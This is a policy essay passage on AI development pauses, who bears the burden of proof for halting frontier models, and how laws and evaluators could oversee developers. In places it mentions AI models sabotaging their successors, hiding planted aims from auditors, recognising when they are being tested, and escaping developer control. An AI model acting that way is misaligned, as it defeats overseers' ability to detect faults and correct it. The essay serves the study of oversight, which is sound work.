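Critics warn that chips will pile up during a pause and make the restart abrupt. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* lists ways a pause could increase the danger, including a sudden jump in capability and research moving underground or to less strict countries.

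Gan's formulas allow a rough estimate of the effect. They assume that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every twelve. Suppose capability research stops for the first 12 months while the stock of chips keeps growing. The company then completes the same research in about 11 months instead of 18, finishing at month 23, so the 12-month pause delays the final system by only about five months. Safety researchers still get nearly the full year before the first new advances, but the later and more dangerous ones follow each other much faster than they would have without the pause. A rule that continued to limit research after the pause would avoid this by slowing the restart.

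wolajacy fears the opposite, that a pause "probably equals an AI winter" because investors will leave. That would also hurt safety research, which depends on the same companies for its money and chips. But the two objections weaken each other, because chips won't pile up if nobody is paying for them. The length of the pause probably decides which is the greater worry. Anthropic buys most of its computing power under commitments lasting several years, so its supply would largely survive a pause of a few months, whereas a pause of ten years could outlast investors' patience. Grace's reply that people won't forget something so valuable is reassuring about a restart, but not about who would fund the research until then.

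A company or country that pauses alone has much less time, because its rivals can catch up. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a reliable scan is still more than three years away, a lead of that length is too short to wait for it. Lifland would therefore have the United States pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have it resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

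### Alexander and Irving on pausing alone

On October 31, 2026, Alexander coined the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", to describe the view that careful companies must stop regardless of what their rivals do, that their employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI even if others keep racing. He objected that this leaves no plan if the race continues. If a global pause fails, he wants the most safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company allows, perhaps two months or six, and "burn the lead" on alignment research at the last moment. He calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one.

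Three days later, Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accused him of attacking a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a frontier company stops its large training runs and possibly its small-scale capability research. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and moves people to alignment and product work instead of firing them. If other frontier companies don't follow, it resumes training.

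Alexander expects a company to agree more readily to a promise like "we will pause if you do". Irving disputes that this is always easier, since the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing. His own version, in which the company pauses first, has the same weakness, because somebody must decide whether the rivals have followed. But the company would already be paused during any argument about that, whereas under a conditional promise it would still be training.

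In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that a global pause may well fail and that people need a good fallback, but expected reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to help even if a global pause failed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback amounts in practice to accelerating AI development.

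Most of this dispute is about capability restraint, specifically who would stop and who would follow. Irving's pause could easily end before researchers had learned much, and its main value would be the chance of starting a longer, shared one. Alexander's plan does include the claim that a month of safety research is worth most at the very end. Under Gan's model, spending early is better unless safety research becomes productive much faster as models improve. Safety research probably did so between 2023 and 2026, if Amodei is right about the bacteria. But today's models already show many of the faults that researchers want to study. Later models would mainly add research labour, which a developer would have least reason to trust when it was most capable. Dickens also doubts that companies would stop at the last moment, when stopping would mean a certain loss and continuing only a possible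 catastrophe.

### A target and a test

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting" (halting further progress) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe enough). Green-lighting is harder to arrange between countries because inspectors may need to see algorithms that each side wants to keep secret. Governments could begin with a halt and work out how to approve further steps later, but if they can't hold the halt for long, they will need that approval process quickly.

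Most proposals are vaguer about the second half. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which *Pause Advocacy* quotes, would keep a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as well as strong public support. This sets a condition for lifting the ban but doesn't specify what researchers should work on or how they could tell they were getting closer.

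A pause would work better if people set a research target before it starts, because companies with idle chips would have a reason to weaken it. One target could come from the hidden-aim game. In 2026, an AI auditor without the training data found the planted aim in 12–15% of attempts. The target for the first year might be to find it in 50% of attempts while wrongly accusing no more than one sound model in 20. A separate team would prepare the models, using methods the auditors had never seen, and would include some sound ones. These targets are only examples, and meeting them would not prove that the tools catch faults that arise naturally. But if the rate were still 15% after a year with more staff, more chips and unchanging models, researchers would probably be short of ideas, and there would be little reason to expect a second year of the same work to do better.

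## Who must prove what, and to what standard

Even after a pause, a developer may see no sign of a hidden fault in a model that has crossed a threshold, but be unable to prove there isn't one. When the evidence can't settle whether to continue, the decision depends on which side has to prove its case (the burden of proof) and how strong the proof has to be (the standard of proof).

### A break-even rule

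A simpler version of the earlier comparison between stopping and continuing is to halt if

p × L > D,

where p is again the probability that a halt would prevent a catastrophe, L is the loss in that catastrophe and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 1,000 and D is 5. The two sides are equal when p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Above that, halting is cheaper.

Now suppose the evidence shows only that p is below 2%. The expected loss from continuing could be anything from 0 to 20, and the loss from delay is 5, so the evidence doesn't show which is larger. The model stays halted if the developer has to prove that p is below 0.5%, and goes ahead if a regulator has to prove that p is above 0.5%, because neither can prove it.

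Establishing safety from a clean track record would take a long time. If 150 comparable models were used without a catastrophe, the 3/n rule would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 2% on the chance of catastrophe per model. Lowering that bound to 0.5% would take 600 such models.

The standard of proof can matter as much as who bears the burden. Suppose assessors think there is a 30% chance that p is above the break-even point. A developer that must show that p is probably below it will succeed, but one that must show this with 95% confidence will fail. A law that puts the burden on developers can therefore still let most models through if the standard of proof is low.

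People can always get an answer by averaging over their uncertainty about p, but the answer depends on their starting assumption. If every value of p from 0 to 2% is equally likely, the average is 1%, and the developer should halt. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that p is practically zero and a 10% chance that it is 2% gets an average of 0.2%, and would continue. The evidence doesn't favour either assumption, so somebody has to decide whose to use.

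The rule also treats each decision separately. A developer that takes a 0.5% risk with each of 20 models breaks even every time, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5%. Ordinary gains and losses average out over many decisions, but after an irreversible catastrophe there would be no later decisions to offset the loss. A halt can usually be lifted later, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer when the possible loss is permanent. This reason is weaker if, as wolajacy fears, a halt might become permanent too.

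Finally, the rule adds up losses without considering who bears them. Suppose the company bears 4 of the 5 units lost to the delay. In a catastrophe it can't lose more than it is worth, say 10 of the 1,000 units. Its break-even probability is then 4/10, or 40%, which is 80 times society's. The people making the decision may care about more than the company's finances, but its commercial interests would push them towards continuing. An official who would be blamed for a catastrophe but not for a delayed cure has the opposite incentive.

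### How regulators approve medicines and aircraft

In June 2026, Amodei called for AI rules like those for cars, planes and drugs, with rigorous testing and the power to block a model that doesn't meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Drug and aviation regulators often approve products without the kind of understanding a strict pause rule would demand.

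A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show in controlled trials that it works and is acceptably safe, but doesn't have to explain how it works. Doctors have for decades prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder, although researchers still don't fully understand its mechanism. The burden of proof is on the manufacturer, so if the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market.

Drug trials can replace an explanation of how a drug works because the participants resemble the future patients. Trials still miss rare harms, so regulators keep watching after approval and can have a drug withdrawn. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its US approval, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

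AI has only partial equivalents of drug trials. Testing a model on replayed conversations doesn't cover new abilities, and a model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is in a trial. Companies can release a model to a few customers first, which works well for harms that build up case by case but badly for sabotage, because the first clear sign of sabotage might be a catastrophe.

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers within hours, which is faster than any drug recall. But it can't recall parameters that somebody has published or stolen. Withdrawing a model also wouldn't undo any damage it had done to its successor's training.

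Aviation software is more like AI in that one failure can kill hundreds of people, and no practical amount of testing can demonstrate the reliability aircraft need. Regulators therefore approve it largely on the basis of how the manufacturer developed it. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for civil aircraft, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Software whose failure would have worse consequences must pass more checks, including some by people who didn't write the code.

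AI developers can document their data, training and reviews, but they can't trace a requirement such as "do not sabotage your successor" to particular parameters. Aviation has decades of flights showing that software made through its development process is usually safe, whereas AI research has only begun to connect training choices with later behaviour, as in Anthropic's comparison of differently trained versions of Mythos 5.

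The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much the burden of proof matters when a good process fails. In two crashes that killed 346 people, flight software responded to false sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would react in time. The second crash was on March 10, 2019, and China's regulator grounded the plane the next day. The US regulator said it had no basis for doing the same, then grounded the plane on March 13, after new evidence linked the two crashes. For two days, the regulators reached opposite decisions on similar information because the US regulator wanted evidence before grounding the plane, whereas China's wanted reassurance before letting it fly again.

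### Where AI law puts the burden

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires disclosure. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the law, companies face fines if they break the commitments in their published safety frameworks. The state therefore has to prove that a company broke a commitment, which is hard if the company committed to little. The company doesn't have to prove that its model is safe.

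The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to proceed only if they judge those risks acceptable. This puts the burden of proof on developers but also lets them decide whether they have met it. The code is voluntary, but according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the European Commission has indicated that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn, but the model stays on the market until the Commission acts.

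The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, contains something close to the break-even rule. It defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. But it compares the risk with all the model's benefits, even though a halt only postpones them. Suppose the benefits total 50, the expected loss from catastrophe is 20, and a delay would reduce the benefits by 5. The model would pass the bill's test, although a delay that removed the risk would prevent an expected loss of 20 and give up only 5 in benefits.

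Under the bill, the largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed assessor, which would report at least every six months. The assessor could recommend corrections but not halt anything. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

If the developer challenged the order, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported it, which is a fairly low standard. A first order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time. The model could restart as soon as the government could no longer show that the danger was imminent, which a typical company pause rule would not allow.

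Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

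The draft also sets a demanding standard of proof. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm to the developer, its users and the public from blocking the model (D in the break-even rule). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm from *not* blocking it (p × L in the rule).

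Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes how, on June 12, the Commerce Department had used export-control law to order the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for everyone in response. According to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026), Amodei called the government's concern vague and said it came from a misunderstanding, though he still thought the government should be able to restrict dangerous technology. An official who can halt a model on weak evidence could also use that power to punish a company. Judicial review is a reasonable protection against this, but it doesn't require a standard as high as the draft's.

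The company has since said it will revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended Anthropic's overall record but agreed that some of the actions its critics listed were mistakes.

Amodei's proposals of November 30 are stricter than the draft. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he wants the government to be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if it presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", even if the risk isn't imminent. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. But in the passages Stanton quotes, Amodei doesn't specify who would have to prove that a risk was unacceptable, or how convincingly. If a model's risk is known only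 to be below 2%, those details would determine whether the government could block it.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but someone must prove fault after the harm has happened. A company also can't pay more than it is worth, which is why the company's break-even probability was so high in the example above.

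A deadline can also shift the burden of proof. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework that would require a government body, CAISI, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If CAISI had too few staff to finish on time, the developer could therefore proceed as if the evaluation had been favourable.

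### What evaluators may see

Outside evaluators can use evidence from a model's internals only if they have access to it, and the main laws and proposals differ widely in the access they offer. The table includes the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of recommendations for governments published in June.

| Law or proposal | Access for outside evaluators or officials |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | No general right of access for outside evaluators |
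| EU AI Act | The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code |
| FRONTIER Act | Unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for the assessment |
| Anthropic's June framework | Unredacted risk reports and system cards, the most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions |
| Amodei's November proposals | "Roughly employee-like access" to safety practices and risk controls |

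None of these provisions specifically mentions a model's activations. Broad terms such as "systems" could cover them, but a developer could dispute that. The FRONTIER Act offers another way to require white-box evidence. An assessor would have to submit its methods for approval to get a licence, and would lose the licence if those methods became obsolete. If interpretability tools became reliable, officials could make their use a condition of the licence without a new law.

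*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) explains why auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. Auditors with access to the parameters can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break the safeguards, instead of guessing. They can also examine the model's activations, or train it further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. The paper also calls for auditors to see information from outside the model, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results. To reduce the risk of theft, auditors could work on the developer's premises or through a restricted interface.

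Some benefits of access to a model's internals don't depend on progress in interpretability. Further training can already reveal abilities that prompts miss, so this access would improve capability tests now, though it can't yet show that a model has no hidden aim.

### Who judges

Amodei proposed in September that every frontier company should give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. By the end of November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators. They can watch training as it happens, so they don't have to rely entirely on a finished model's test results.

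Amodei cites as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the government requires those supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. He compares Amodei's version to the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

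Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the staff around them would eventually apply to join the company. If they earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people who had invested in Anthropic. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and not independent enough, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

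METR has shown some independence, for example by publicly criticising Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. But Karpf's main point is that even an honest evaluator who is there by invitation can only criticise a decision, not stop it, and may lose access by criticising too much. Amodei partly agrees. In November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and asked for a law requiring embedded evaluators.

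A legal requirement wouldn't remove the financial pressure if developers could choose their own assessors. Under Anthropic's draft bill, assessors could certify themselves and take payment from the company they assessed, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to be independent of the industry, but developers would still hire them. Anthropic's June framework suggests stronger protections, including payment from a common fund, a waiting period before an assessor can join a developer, and random assignment of highly rated assessors. Random assignment would help most, because an assessor would have no reason to please a company that couldn't decide whether to rehire it.

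The June framework also includes an option that would let a government agency seek a ban on releasing further models without proving that a model is dangerous, if an independent evaluator hadn't had enough time or access for a proper assessment. Missing evidence would then count against the developer, which gives it a reason to cooperate. But this doesn't help if evaluators have had all the time and access they asked for and still can't tell whether the model is safe. Legislators have to decide in advance whether the developer must stop or may continue in those cases.
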